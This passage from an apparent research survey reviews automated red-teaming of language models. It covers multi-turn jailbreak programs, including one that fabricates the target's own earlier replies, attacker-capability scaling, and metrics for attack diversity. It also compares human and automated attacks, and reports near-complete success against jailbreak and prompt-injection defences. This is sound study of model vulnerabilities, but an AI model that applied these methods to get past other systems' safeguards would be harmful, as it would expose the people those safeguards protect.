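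Two later programs gave the attacker model more choices. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) lists several known tactics in the attacker model's instructions, and the model picks among them after every reply. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between several models. A planner writes different plans for the conversation, each with its own persona, another model carries out a plan turn by turn, and a third scores the replies.

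Attacking over a conversation also adds a difficulty, because each refusal stays in the conversation and makes another more likely. *AJAR* (2026) therefore deletes failed messages and continues from an earlier point. With X-Teaming, this helped mostly on the harder requests, such as those about cybercrime or chemical and biological weapons, and did little for the others. In the same experiments, giving the target tools, such as the ability to run code, made some requests easier to jailbreak and others harder.

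*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Cortés-Delgado and colleagues, 2026) searches over whole invented conversations. Its program writes the entire dialogue, including the target's earlier replies, and submits it in one query with the harmful request at the end. The target treats the invented replies as its own. The attack requires an interface that lets the caller supply both sides of a conversation, as many companies' APIs do.

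The program groups its earlier dialogues by score, from 0 to 5, and usually picks examples from the best group. With K groups, the probability of picking group i is

pᵢ = 0.9 × exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) + 0.1/K

where s is a group's score, rescaled, and τ is a number that shrinks as the search goes on. Suppose there are three groups with rescaled scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and τ is 0.1. The program picks the best group 81% of the time and the worst 5% of the time. When τ falls to 0.05, the best group's share rises to about 92%, and the last term ensures that no group's share drops below 3%.

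A language model then writes a new dialogue based on these examples and on one of five ways of framing the conversation, chosen at random, such as role-play, a story, or a discussion of why some process has gone wrong. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues started with nine framings and dropped four that didn't help, including task splitting. This is unsurprising because the judge scores only the reply to the final message, so it would give a split task a low score, as PAIR's judge would. Searching over conversations makes task splitting possible, but it would score well only with a judge that reads all the answers together.

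They tested the program on 50 HarmBench requests and counted a reply as a success if it was nearly complete (a score of 4 or 5). It succeeded on every request with three open models and on 90% with GPT-OSS-120B, which half of the attacks in Fang and colleagues' suite had never broken. On that model, Crescendo succeeded on 56% of requests and a set of handwritten jailbreaks succeeded on 8%.

The 40 most harmful attacks on GPT-OSS-120B were then tested unchanged on closed models. They worked 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 70% on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are high for fixed text, but the attacks were the best of a long search. The Claude results measure only how well the attacks transfer, so a search run directly against those models might do better.

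### How much the attacker model's ability matters

In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that imitate human testers on more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply when the target was more capable than the attacker. An attacker's success also correlated with its scores on the social science part of a general knowledge test, which fits the idea that these attacks work by persuasion. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that human attackers, whose ability stays about the same, may become ineffective as models improve. This extrapolates from models attacking models, and a knowledge test doesn't measure people's ability to use tools, share what works and spend weeks on one target.

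A stored library seems to make up for some of an attacker model's weakness. AutoDAN-Turbo's average success rate was 56.4% with Gemma 7B as the attacker model and 57.7% with Llama 3 70B, which is ten times as large. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave the library that GLM-4.5 had built to four other models. The table shows the average success rate on five targets.

| Attacker model using GLM-4.5's library | ASR |
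|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 55% |

Qwen3-8B, the smallest of these models, did about as well as GPT-4o and much better than GLM-4.5 did without retrieval. But ASTRA indexes its lessons by request, and this test seems to have reused the HarmBench requests that its library was built from. For many of them, a weak attacker could therefore look up an attack that had already worked on the same request.

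The library made less difference in a test with AutoDAN-Turbo, in which Liu, Li and colleagues gave seven attacker models the same 21 strategies. Against Llama 2 7B, the success rates were all between 27.5% and 33.8%. Against Llama 3 70B, they ranged from 41.3% with Llama 2 7B as the attacker to 58.8% with Llama 3 70B. The better attackers must have used the strategies more skillfully.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, may not need a library of strategies. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver gave four of them general instructions and let them plan and hold conversations with nine target models, with no further help from people. The overall success rate on 70 harmful requests was 97.14%. That is 68 of the 70 requests, and there were 36 pairings of attacker and target, so the figure probably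 counts a request as a success if any pairing succeeded. A typical attacker's success rate against a typical target must have been lower, perhaps much lower.

### Whether the strategies are new

AutoDAN-Turbo's library contained 73 strategies with Gemma 7B as the attacker model and 56 with Llama 3 70B. The number of entries is a poor measure of how much a program has discovered, since the weaker attacker had the longer list. The program adds an entry if one prompt scores higher than another and the summarizer doesn't match the difference to a strategy already in the library. Showing that a strategy is new would require comparing it with previously published attacks.

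The example on the paper's first page combines an expert's endorsement with the testimony of ordinary users. The combination may be original, but both are among the 40 persuasion techniques that Zeng and colleagues had already taken from social science.

Two other results from Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that the strategies come mostly from the attacker model's existing knowledge. When they moved the library of 21 strategies to new targets and let it grow, it stayed at 21 on all seven targets as long as Llama 2 7B remained the attacker. With other attacker models, it grew to between 23 and 35. If the program had learned its strategies from the targets' weaknesses, a new target should have led to at least a few new entries.

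The human strategies had a similar effect. When Liu, Li and colleagues added the seven at the start, the final library was seven to nine entries larger, about the number they had added. When they added them after the attacker model had gone 3,000 iterations without producing a new strategy, the library grew by 12 to 14 entries. The additions were enough to restart the search, so the model had evidently stopped finding new strategies long before it had exhausted the ones that work.

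Most of the stored strategies are therefore probably tactics that the attacker model had picked up from its training data, or combinations of them. A program that finds the right old tactic for a target is still dangerous, and developers can't train against every combination. But it isn't inventing a new kind of attack, as the people who first used ciphers or personas did. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (October 2026) went back to a fixed list of strategies and improved the judge's feedback, which tells the program when to refine a strategy and when to switch. Its attack outperformed existing automated attacks, especially with few queries, though it was less successful against Claude Haiku 5.5. The paper acknowledges that the fixed list may keep the program from finding new attacks.

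## 2022 to 2026: measuring whether generated attacks differ from one another

A program that reports a hundred successful jailbreaks may have found many weaknesses in a model or the same one a hundred times, and the attack success rate can be identical in both cases. Xu and colleagues point out that two attacks with similar success rates can exploit quite different vulnerabilities, which call for different defenses.

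The problem appeared in one of the first studies to use a language model as the attacker. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for questions that would make a chatbot reply offensively. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, served as the chatbot and also wrote the questions. Only a handwritten prompt guided the chatbot's behavior, so the questions weren't quite jailbreaks in the current sense.

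The researchers first sampled 500,000 questions. According to a classifier trained to recognize offensive text, 3.7% of them (18,444) drew an offensive reply. They then trained the attacker model by reinforcement learning, with the reward

reward = −log(1 − r)

where r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99, so near-certain successes pay far more than doubtful ones. Nothing in this formula makes a new kind of question worth more than another copy of the last good one. To limit repetition, Perez and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the attacker's original habits, measured by how much its token probabilities had changed.

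With a weak penalty, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot gave offensive replies when asked what it would do if nobody could see it. With a somewhat stronger penalty, the attacker's questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human testers.

### Rewarding the attacker for being different

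OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes two common failures of automated attackers, repeating known strategies and trying new ones that don't work. A drift penalty reduces the first failure but worsens the second, because an attacker that stays close to its starting point keeps its variety but learns less about attacking.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, therefore rewarded novelty directly. Their attacker maximizes

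toxicity of the reply − β × drift + λ₁ × randomness + λ₂ × new wording + λ₃ × new meaning

where β and the λs are weights. New wording means sharing few short runs of words with the attacker's earlier prompts. New meaning means having an embedding unlike theirs.

An attacker that keeps picking at random among the same ten prompts is unpredictable but never tries a new one. The novelty rewards shrink each time the attacker repeats itself. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the randomness term alone slightly increased variety in meaning but not in wording, while the novelty terms increased both. Making the attacker sample more randomly also helped less than rewarding novelty. On two models trained to follow instructions, the novelty-seeking attacker drew more toxic replies than the one trained only for success, presumably because it explored more.

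Their test on Llama 2 7B Chat is less convincing. The attacker, a version of GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters, found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier rated as toxic. In all four examples in the paper's main text, however, Llama 2 politely declines to answer an odd question. One reply explains that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier gave it a 94% chance of being toxic. At least some of the 196 successes are therefore the classifier's mistakes. A novelty reward doesn't correct this, because the attacker also gets it for finding new ways to fool the classifier.

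OpenAI researchers tried to separate what an attack asks for from how it asks. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, first had a language model turn a collection of human attacks into thousands of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging the reply. They then trained an attacker to make several attempts at each goal in a row, with the reward

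R = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt and keeps the attacker close to its given goal. The difference term applies to later attempts. Because the terms are multiplied, high scores on some can't make up for failure on another. Beutel and colleagues included a brevity term because the attacker had learned to make its attacks look more varied by adding arbitrary text.

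The difference term is one minus the new prompt's similarity to the closest earlier attempt. If a new prompt has similarities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 to three earlier ones, it scores 0.1, so a near copy of any earlier attempt scores close to zero.

The attacker could still reuse one frame for every goal. In one of the paper's examples, two attacks on different subjects both ask for a satirical opinion piece with the same kind of title. Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the directions in the embeddings that vary with the goals and compared what was left, which they call style. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for the subject and one for the style. Prompts at (3, 1) and (−3, 1) would point in nearly opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.8, but without the first number they would be identical. Real embeddings don't separate subject and style so neatly, and removing the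 directions for many goals would also remove some of the style.

They attacked GPT-4 Turbo with attackers the size of GPT-3.5. They measured success with a general moderation tool, which checked whether a reply was unsafe, and with the yes-or-no questions, which they used to check whether the attacker had achieved its assigned goal. The table shows averages over ten attempts at each of 654 goals. Higher diversity scores mean less similar prompts.

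| Attacker | Unsafe reply | Assigned goal achieved | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only, no training | 1% | – | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for unsafe replies only | 96% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards, as in Hong and colleagues | 69% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals and examples, one attempt | 89% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for overall difference | 86% | 3% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
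| Several attempts, rewarded for difference in style | 79% | 3% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

A success rate doesn't measure how varied an attacker's prompts are. The second and fifth attackers both succeed on every goal if only the best of the ten attempts counts, but the second writes almost the same prompt each time.

The difference rewards worked, although each of the last two attackers did best on the measure it had trained on, and results varied a good deal between training runs. More seriously, the third column shows that the attackers that made several attempts rarely achieved their assigned goals. They drew varied unsafe replies, but mostly not the requested ones. According to Beutel and colleagues, they had largely learned to satisfy the moderation tool and ignore the specific request.

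### What the measures count

Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed measure of diversity. They also noticed that prompts from the attacker rewarded for novelty looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though its scores indicated diversity.

Word overlap is the oldest and simplest measure. Perez and colleagues used Self-BLEU, which scores each prompt by the short runs of words it shares with others from the same attacker. For example, the harmless prompts *Pretend you are a baker and explain how to make rye bread* and *Imagine you run a bakery; describe the steps for a rye loaf* use the same tactic, a persona, but don't share a single pair of neighboring words. *Suppose a baker explains how to make rye bread* and *Write a story where a baker explains how to make rye bread* use different tactics, a hypothetical and a story, but share seven pairs. By word overlap,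 the two persona prompts differ more than the two prompts that use different tactics.

Embedding distance handles synonyms better, but it doesn't separate a prompt's subject from its tactic, as Beutel and colleagues found. Zhao and colleagues' map of prompts for DAGR has the same weakness. An average distance also ignores how many prompts there are. Two very different prompts can have a higher average than a thousand prompts that cover the same ground and much more. In one of Hong and colleagues' tests, an attacker without novelty rewards scored well on embedding diversity among its most toxic successes, but it had only a few.

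Another approach groups the embeddings into clusters and counts the clusters. The count depends on how close two prompts must be to belong together. Put four prompts on a line at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and link any two that are no further apart than some cutoff:

| Cutoff | Clusters |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1 |

Some clustering methods require the researcher to choose the number of clusters. Perez and colleagues sorted their 18,444 successful questions into 100 clusters to see what kinds of failure they contained. The clusters were useful for reading the questions, but the number of clusters doesn't measure how varied the questions were.

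Rainbow Teaming's grid of subjects and styles allows two further measures. Archive coverage is the share of cells that contain a successful prompt, and the quality-diversity score is the sum of the best scores in every cell. The quality-diversity score combines how many cells are filled with how well their prompts score, which a developer might want to know separately. In a grid of 100 cells, an attacker with prompts scoring 0.9 in 50 cells gets 45, and so does one with prompts scoring 0.5 in 90 cells. Both measures depend on the grid, which has no cell for tactics its designers didn't think of, and both count a cell as filled even if its prompt is in the wrong style.

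Researchers can also count distinct successes per request, as Jiang and colleagues did when they compared WildTeaming with PAIR. This count matters for defense because, if only one tactic works for a request, the developer can make that request safe by blocking the tactic. But researchers must still decide when two successes are distinct, which requires one of the other measures or a person's judgment.

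Xu and colleagues' survey rates attacks by how many prompt variants they produce for one request, with fewer than 10 rated low, 10 to 100 medium and more than 100 high. PAIR gets a high rating, although nearly all of its successes on Vicuna came from role-play. Attacks that put the request into a cipher get a low rating because there are a limited number of ways to apply one. Yet a tester who had run PAIR would probably learn more from trying a cipher than from another hundred PAIR prompts.

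### Counting tactics

None of these measures counts tactics directly. Suppose two attackers each try 125 requests and succeed on 100, so both have an attack success rate of 80%. Attacker A uses a persona for 90 of its successes and task splitting for 10. Attacker B uses a persona for 40, fiction for 30, a hypothetical for 20 and task splitting for 10. If p is the share of successes that belong to each tactic, then

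effective number of tactics = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

The sum inside is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the successes are spread. An attacker that uses four tactics equally often gets exactly 4, and one that uses a single tactic gets 1. For the two attackers:

A: −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325, and exp(0.325) ≈ 1.4

B: −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.280, and exp(1.280) ≈ 3.6

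Simply counting tactics would give 2 and 4, which makes A look more varied than it is. If the developer trained the target to refuse all personas and the attackers didn't change their methods, A's success rate would fall from 80% to 8% and B's to 48%.

These numbers are only as good as the list of tactics. Someone working from a list as broad as Rababah and colleagues' three families might file personas, fiction and hypotheticals together. Another list might distinguish nine kinds of persona. If both attackers used all nine equally often, the results would be:

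| List of tactics | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Personas, fiction and hypotheticals count as one tactic | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Four separate tactics | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Nine kinds of persona, other tactics as before | 10.0 | 8.7 |

The prompts are the same in every row, but B ties with A on the first list, leads on the second and trails on the third. Published lists differ more than these three do. Jiang and colleagues' tactics form 5,688 clusters, while Zymet and colleagues sorted one program's successes, drawn from the same collection, into nine families. Whoever writes the list can therefore determine, perhaps unintentionally, which attacker looks more varied. The fairest list would probably be one that its writer finished before seeing either attacker's prompts.

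The labels can also be wrong, since a language model usually assigns them. The model may split one tactic into several, as GPT-4 did with Zeng and colleagues' persuasion prompts. Random mistakes also make an attacker look more varied. Suppose a third attacker uses only personas, and the labeling model mislabels 8 of its 100 successes, putting two under each of four other tactics. Its effective number of tactics is then 1.5, slightly higher than attacker A's, although A actually uses two. Attackers with little variety are therefore the hardest to rank, and a person should check at least a sample of the labels.

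### Jailbreak-Zero: four goals at once

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, measured both the variety and the success of attacks and examined the trade-off between them. The attacker receives descriptions of 14 categories of harm, such as violent crime or privacy violations, and invents its own requests instead of working from a fixed list. Without a list of tactics, it writes thousands of prompts at once, and the researchers keep those that work.

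They scored the results on four measures:

- Success is the share of prompts that draw an unsafe reply all five times the target answers them.
- Risk coverage is the share of harm categories in which more than 10% of the prompts succeed.
- Semantic diversity is the number of clusters among 1,000 successful prompts per category, or among all of them if there are fewer.
- Fidelity compares the perplexity of real users' prompts with that of the attacker's, using a small model trained on real conversations.

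A fidelity of 0.5 means the attacker's prompts are about twice as surprising to that model as real users' prompts. To avoid counting near copies as separate successes, Hu and colleagues discard a prompt if its overlap in word pairs with an earlier success is a third or more.

The attacker was Gemma 3 27B, the target Llama 3.1 8B, and the judge Llama Guard 3. The researchers compared the untrained attacker with versions trained on its own successful and unsuccessful prompts. For some versions, they removed near-duplicates from the training examples or added examples that favored realistic wording.

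| Version of the attacker | Success | Categories covered, of 14 | Clusters per category | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.1% | 9 | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, steered toward new topics and realistic wording | 15.2% | 7 | 216 | 0.480 |
| Trained on successes | 56.2% | 13 | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on varied successes | 52.5% | 12 | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained on successes and realistic wording | 50.9% | 12 | 169 | 0.553 |
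| Trained on all three | 48.4% | 12 | 321 | 0.506 |

Training on successes alone made the attacker more than twice as effective, but slightly less varied and less realistic. This is a milder form of what Perez and colleagues saw. Removing near-duplicates from the training examples nearly doubled the number of clusters and lowered success by about four points, which seems a good trade for a developer who wants varied examples. The last version beats the untrained attacker on all four measures, but on each measure some other trained version beats it. Hu and colleagues call this result Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available change improves one measure without making another worse. The table shows only that no other version they tried beats it on all four measures.

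The coverage measure has a sharp threshold, so a category counts as safe when 9.9% of prompts succeed and as covered when 10.1% do. The average success rate is therefore a useful check on it. The measure also doesn't show how many tactics an attacker uses, because a single fictional frame could cover all 14 categories.

Hu and colleagues say their diversity measure captures both themes and attack strategies, but the clusters come from embeddings of whole prompts, and the instruction that steers the untrained attacker toward variety asks for a new topic. The 321 clusters could therefore contain many tactics or only a few. The researchers had another model, Claude 3.7, describe the strategies behind some of the prompts, and they list three for each of three categories, but they don't count how many there are. The number of clusters changed a great deal with the cutoff for grouping prompts,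 but training on varied successes gave more clusters than ordinary training at every cutoff they tried, so that ranking is more reliable than the counts.

Fidelity is higher for prompts that resemble ordinary conversation. That suits a company estimating how often its users will get harmful replies. It may be the wrong target for finding what a determined attacker could do, because people who write jailbreaks don't write like ordinary users.

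Training could also narrow the attacker. Hu and colleagues trained it on nine categories and tested it on the five in which the untrained attacker had mostly failed. Moderate training helped on those five as well, but beyond about 3,000 examples per category, its success on them declined. The researchers attribute the decline to overfitting to strategies that suited the first nine.

On HarmBench, where the requests are fixed, the untrained attacker reached success rates of 99.5% on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It wrote 1,000 prompts per request, tried them on two smaller models, and sent the best 30 to the target. With the same attacker model and number of attacker queries, it succeeded on 92% of requests with Claude 3.5, against 28% for PAIR and 37.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Writing many prompts in parallel did better than refining a few, but these rates don't show how many different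 tactics succeeded. On GPT-5 the same method reached at most 23%, and 0% at a medium reasoning setting, where the system mostly returned errors.

The researchers also trained the target to refuse the successful prompts, retrained the attacker against the updated target, and repeated this once. The attacker's success rate fell only from 48.4% to 39.4%, and its number of clusters from 321 to 306. If the prompts had all exploited one weakness, two rounds of training should have lowered these figures more. The test offers some independent evidence that the attacker has many weaknesses to exploit, which embedding clusters alone can't establish.

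### New attacks and new combinations

Diversity is how much an attacker's prompts differ from one another, while the novelty that matters for discovering new kinds of attack is how much they differ from what people already knew. A program that uses every tactic on an old list equally often can produce very diverse prompts with no novelty.

Perez and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind. They listed the 100 phrases in the attacker's questions that most often led to offensive replies, and found that 35 never appeared in a collection of messages by human testers. They concluded that automated and human testing complement each other. But the attacker had many more chances to use an unusual phrase because it wrote half a million questions, far more than the human testers, and a new phrase isn't necessarily a new tactic.

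*Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a paper at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, makes the comparison at the level of tactics. It breaks published attacks into reusable skills, such as adopting a persona or hiding words in a code, and asks how far later attacks recombine earlier ones. In simplified form, the test tries to write a later attack as

new attack ≈ w₁ × skill₁ + w₂ × skill₂ + …

with most of the weights w equal to zero. An attack in which a fictional baker answers in code would need two old skills and leave nothing unexplained. An attack that no small set of old skills can approximate would be new in a stronger sense. Drawing on 32 attack papers from two years, the study concludes that later attacks are largely combinations of earlier skills, and that the old skills explain more of them as the collection grows.

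The last finding is partly to be expected, because a dictionary with enough entries can describe almost anything. Jiang and colleagues' thousands of tactics, for example, would probably include something close to any new prompt. A language model that describes attacks may also label a new trick with the nearest familiar name. Requiring that only a few skills have nonzero weight limits the first problem but not the second.

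The paper's stronger evidence is that models trained to refuse varied combinations of known skills also resisted attacks they hadn't seen, including some that run over several messages. This result is less vulnerable to disputes about the list of skills, because whether a model refuses an attack doesn't depend on how anyone labeled it.

Even if every later attack is a combination, developers can't collect them all. Fifty skills allow 19,600 combinations of three, and Wei and colleagues found that a combination can succeed much more often than any of its parts. The study covers attacks by researchers, who are likely to build on one another's papers. People who write jailbreaks for other reasons may draw on different sources.

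## 2024 to 2025: human testers and automated attacks on the same defenses

Three studies from 2024 and 2025 set human testers and attacker programs on the same targets to find out whether the programs could replace people, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, people did far better than programs. In the second, users who automated their attacks did better than users who typed them by hand. In the third, one program did about as well as the best single person but worse than a crowd.

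### Conversations with four defended models

In August 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues) reported attacks by experienced testers at Scale AI on four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Two of the defenses, RR and Cygnet, interfere with the model's internal activations when it begins to produce harmful content. LAT trains the model while disturbing its activations, and DeRTa teaches it to refuse partway through a reply as well as at the start. Cygnet is a closed product of Gray Swan AI, and the other three are public.

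The testers worked on 240 HarmBench requests through a chat window. Each had 30 minutes per request and could send any number of messages, but couldn't see token probabilities or edit the model's replies. If the first tester succeeded only partly, a second tried without seeing the first attempt. If a reviewer rejected a claimed success, a third tried. A request therefore got at most three testers and 90 minutes.

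Li and colleagues used HarmBench's default settings to run six automated attacks against the three public defenses: GCG, its predecessor AutoPrompt, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, PAIR, and a method that samples prompts from a language model without feedback. For the ensemble result, they counted a request as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded on it.

| Defense | People | Ensemble of six programs | Best single program |
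|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% (PAIR) |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% (PAIR) |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% (GCG) |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% in its developers' own tests | – |

Li and colleagues report that human testers had success rates above 70% against defenses that kept automated attacks to single-digit rates. This summary fits LAT and Cygnet best. Testers stayed well below 70% on RR, and DeRTa was also weak against automated attacks. Cygnet's 0% isn't directly comparable with the testers' rate, because its developers may have given the model different instructions.

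Judging errors probably don't explain the gaps. GPT-4o flagged 630 replies to the automated attacks as harmful, and human reviewers confirmed 464. A human jailbreak counted only if the tester, a reviewer and then GPT-4o all accepted it, and GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of those the reviewers approved.

Neither kind of automated search succeeded often against RR or LAT. PAIR succeeded on 13 of the 240 requests against RR and 14 against LAT, and GCG succeeded on 7 against each. Against DeRTa, the ensemble of automated attacks succeeded almost twice as often as the best single attack, so the attacks must have succeeded on partly different requests.

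The testers labeled each successful jailbreak with its main tactic, from a list that Scale AI had built up over dozens of commercial projects:

- asking directly
- getting the model to repeat or expand on a harmful statement
- a series of harmless-looking messages that add up to the request
- dictating what the reply must contain
- hiding the request among harmless text, synonyms or code
- asking for a particular format
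- framing, which includes fiction, personas, hypotheticals and urgency

Asking directly, hiding the request and the series of harmless-looking messages worked on all four defenses.

In a survey, the testers described learning how each defense behaved. A single suspicious word could turn RR's output into gibberish for the rest of the conversation, so testers worked out which words to avoid. Fiction, normally one of their best tactics, worked poorly on RR. Another tactic worked well on DeRTa and Cygnet but hardly at all on LAT, and a tester who had relied on it found a replacement. Testers could use what they learned on one request for the next, whereas PAIR and GCG start over with each request. Some of the human attacks also relied partly on a model, since one tester had a second chatbot write fake scholarly articles to use on Cygnet.

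A further experiment used a model from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge through machine unlearning. Human testers recovered the information for 22 of 43 questions, compared with 11 for the ensemble and 5 for the best single program. The testers lacked expertise in biology, had no time limit, and spent 240 hours in total. Successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average, or about seven and a half hours altogether, so nearly all of the remaining time presumably went into failed attempts.

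### How much the extra messages mattered

The programs sent single prompts while the testers held conversations, so the study can't separate the effect of human skill from the effect of extra messages. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one message. If the other 8% were spread evenly over the defenses, people succeeded with a single message on only about 4% of the requests to RR and 6% of those to LAT, fewer than the ensemble did. The testers could surely have done better in one message if they had needed to, but the results don't show that people write better single prompts than programs do. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, the automated attack most like what the testers did, because its code wasn't available.

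Later work shows that automated attacks also work better over several messages. The attacker program in *AutoAdv* (2025) succeeded 35% of the time with one message and 86% with five. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations exposed more failures than single prompts for the same harmful goals.

However, five messages are also five chances to succeed. Five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed with probability

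1 − 0.65^5 ≈ 88%

which is slightly more than AutoAdv achieved in conversation. The true rate for five separate tries would be lower, because some requests are harder than others. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from steering the conversation. *MT-JailBench* (2026) raises the same problem for multi-turn attacks in general, where a higher success rate may reflect better prompts, better decisions about what to send next, or simply a larger budget.

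### People with and without scripts

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, seemed to find the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. They analyzed 400 days of activity on Crucible, a free website where the security company Dreadnode lets people practice attacking language models. Its 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges.

Each success rate is the share of user-challenge pairs in which the user solved the challenge. Users who automated at least part of their attack succeeded in 69.5% of 347 pairs, compared with 47.6% of about 6,300 pairs for users who worked entirely by hand.

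Mulla and colleagues had to infer which users had automated their attacks. They divided each user's attempts at a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. They classified sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, as automated, and sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual. For less obvious cases, they used a trained classifier and then two language models, and labeled a session automated if either model judged it to be. They acknowledge that this probably mislabeled some manual sessions as automated.

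Unlike in Li and colleagues' comparison, a person was involved in every automated attack. In 187 of the 347 pairings, the same user also attacked the challenge by hand. The success rate was 63.1% in these mixed cases and 76.9% in the fully automated ones. The study therefore compares people who used scripts with people who didn't, and it provides little evidence about whether a program can come up with its own tactics.

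The challenges also differed from jailbreaks because they didn't require the model to write the kind of content that safety training teaches it to refuse. Many asked the user to extract a secret string, called a flag, that the model had been told to protect. Others involved the tools or databases connected to a model. Flags also suit automation, because a script can check every reply for one without making mistakes, while a jailbreak program has to rely on a judge that can be wrong.

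Among the successful attacks that Mulla and colleagues describe, one resembles local search and another resembles a change of tactic. In the first, an automated session sent hundreds of variations on a database query and got the flag on its 614th attempt, after slightly misspelling the name of the protected table. In the second, a person got a flag on the 12th attempt by presenting the request as a riddle. These examples are hand-picked, but they show how a large number of attempts can make up for small changes between them.

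Users also chose whether to automate. Mulla and colleagues warn that people rarely write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes, so the automated attempts lean toward harder challenges. This difference in difficulty doesn't explain the gap in success rates. If the manual users had attempted the challenges in the same proportions as the automating users, their success rate would still have been about 48%, based on the figures for each challenge.

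Persistence and skill are more likely explanations. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer, and 41.1% never solved anything. People who send a few messages out of curiosity and leave count as manual failures, since hardly anyone writes a script for so few messages. The users who did write scripts had probably decided to keep going, and many of them presumably already knew more about attacking models.

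Automated sessions also involved far more attempts than manual ones, which averaged 8.0. Mulla and colleagues give an average of 472.5 for automated sessions, but that can't be right for all 868 of them, since they would then total nearly twice the number of attempts on the whole platform. Subtracting the manual attempts from the platform total leaves an average of at most about 72 per automated session.

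On these figures, manual users needed roughly 50 attempts for each challenge they solved, and automating users needed roughly 260. These estimates are crude because they count the mixed users' manual attempts with everyone else's and because a few people made a large share of the attempts (one user made 37,698). Still, they suggest that the scripts' advantage came from the number of attempts rather than their quality.

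The published solve times are less useful. Mulla and colleagues report that successful manual users were generally faster, but they also give a manual solve time for a challenge that, according to their table, nobody solved by hand.

### Twelve defenses and a prize competition

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on 12 defenses whose original papers mostly reported attack success rates close to zero. They adapted each attack to the defense and gave it a large budget. Only two of the 12 defend against jailbreaks, and the others defend against prompt injection.

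| Defense | Purpose | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Jailbreaks | GCG | 96% |
| RPO | Jailbreaks | Attacker model trained by reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Trained attacker model | 100% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Trained attacker model | 100% |
| Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Trained attacker model | Over 80% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | Search guided by a language model | About 95% or more |
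| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Prompt injection | Search guided by a language model | About 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Prompt injection | Search guided by a language model | 71% |
| MELON | Prompt injection | Search guided by a language model | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

RPO adds protective text, optimized against known attacks, to the prompt. It is the only defense here on which a token-level search can be compared directly with an attacker model that writes whole passages, and the two did about equally well. The attacks' success rates depend on the model behind the defense. With GPT-5 Mini, the guided search succeeded 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the defense, and only 75% of the time with no defense.

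Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated attack only on prompt injection. They held an online competition with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The challenges came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles tasks such as managing messages, calendars and travel bookings. Contestants wrote text that the agent would come across during its task, then watched the agent's reasoning and actions. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

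The competing program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts. A second model scored each result from 1 to 10 so that the search could build on near-misses. The program had up to 800 queries per scenario but only one run, so it could not start over if it got stuck.

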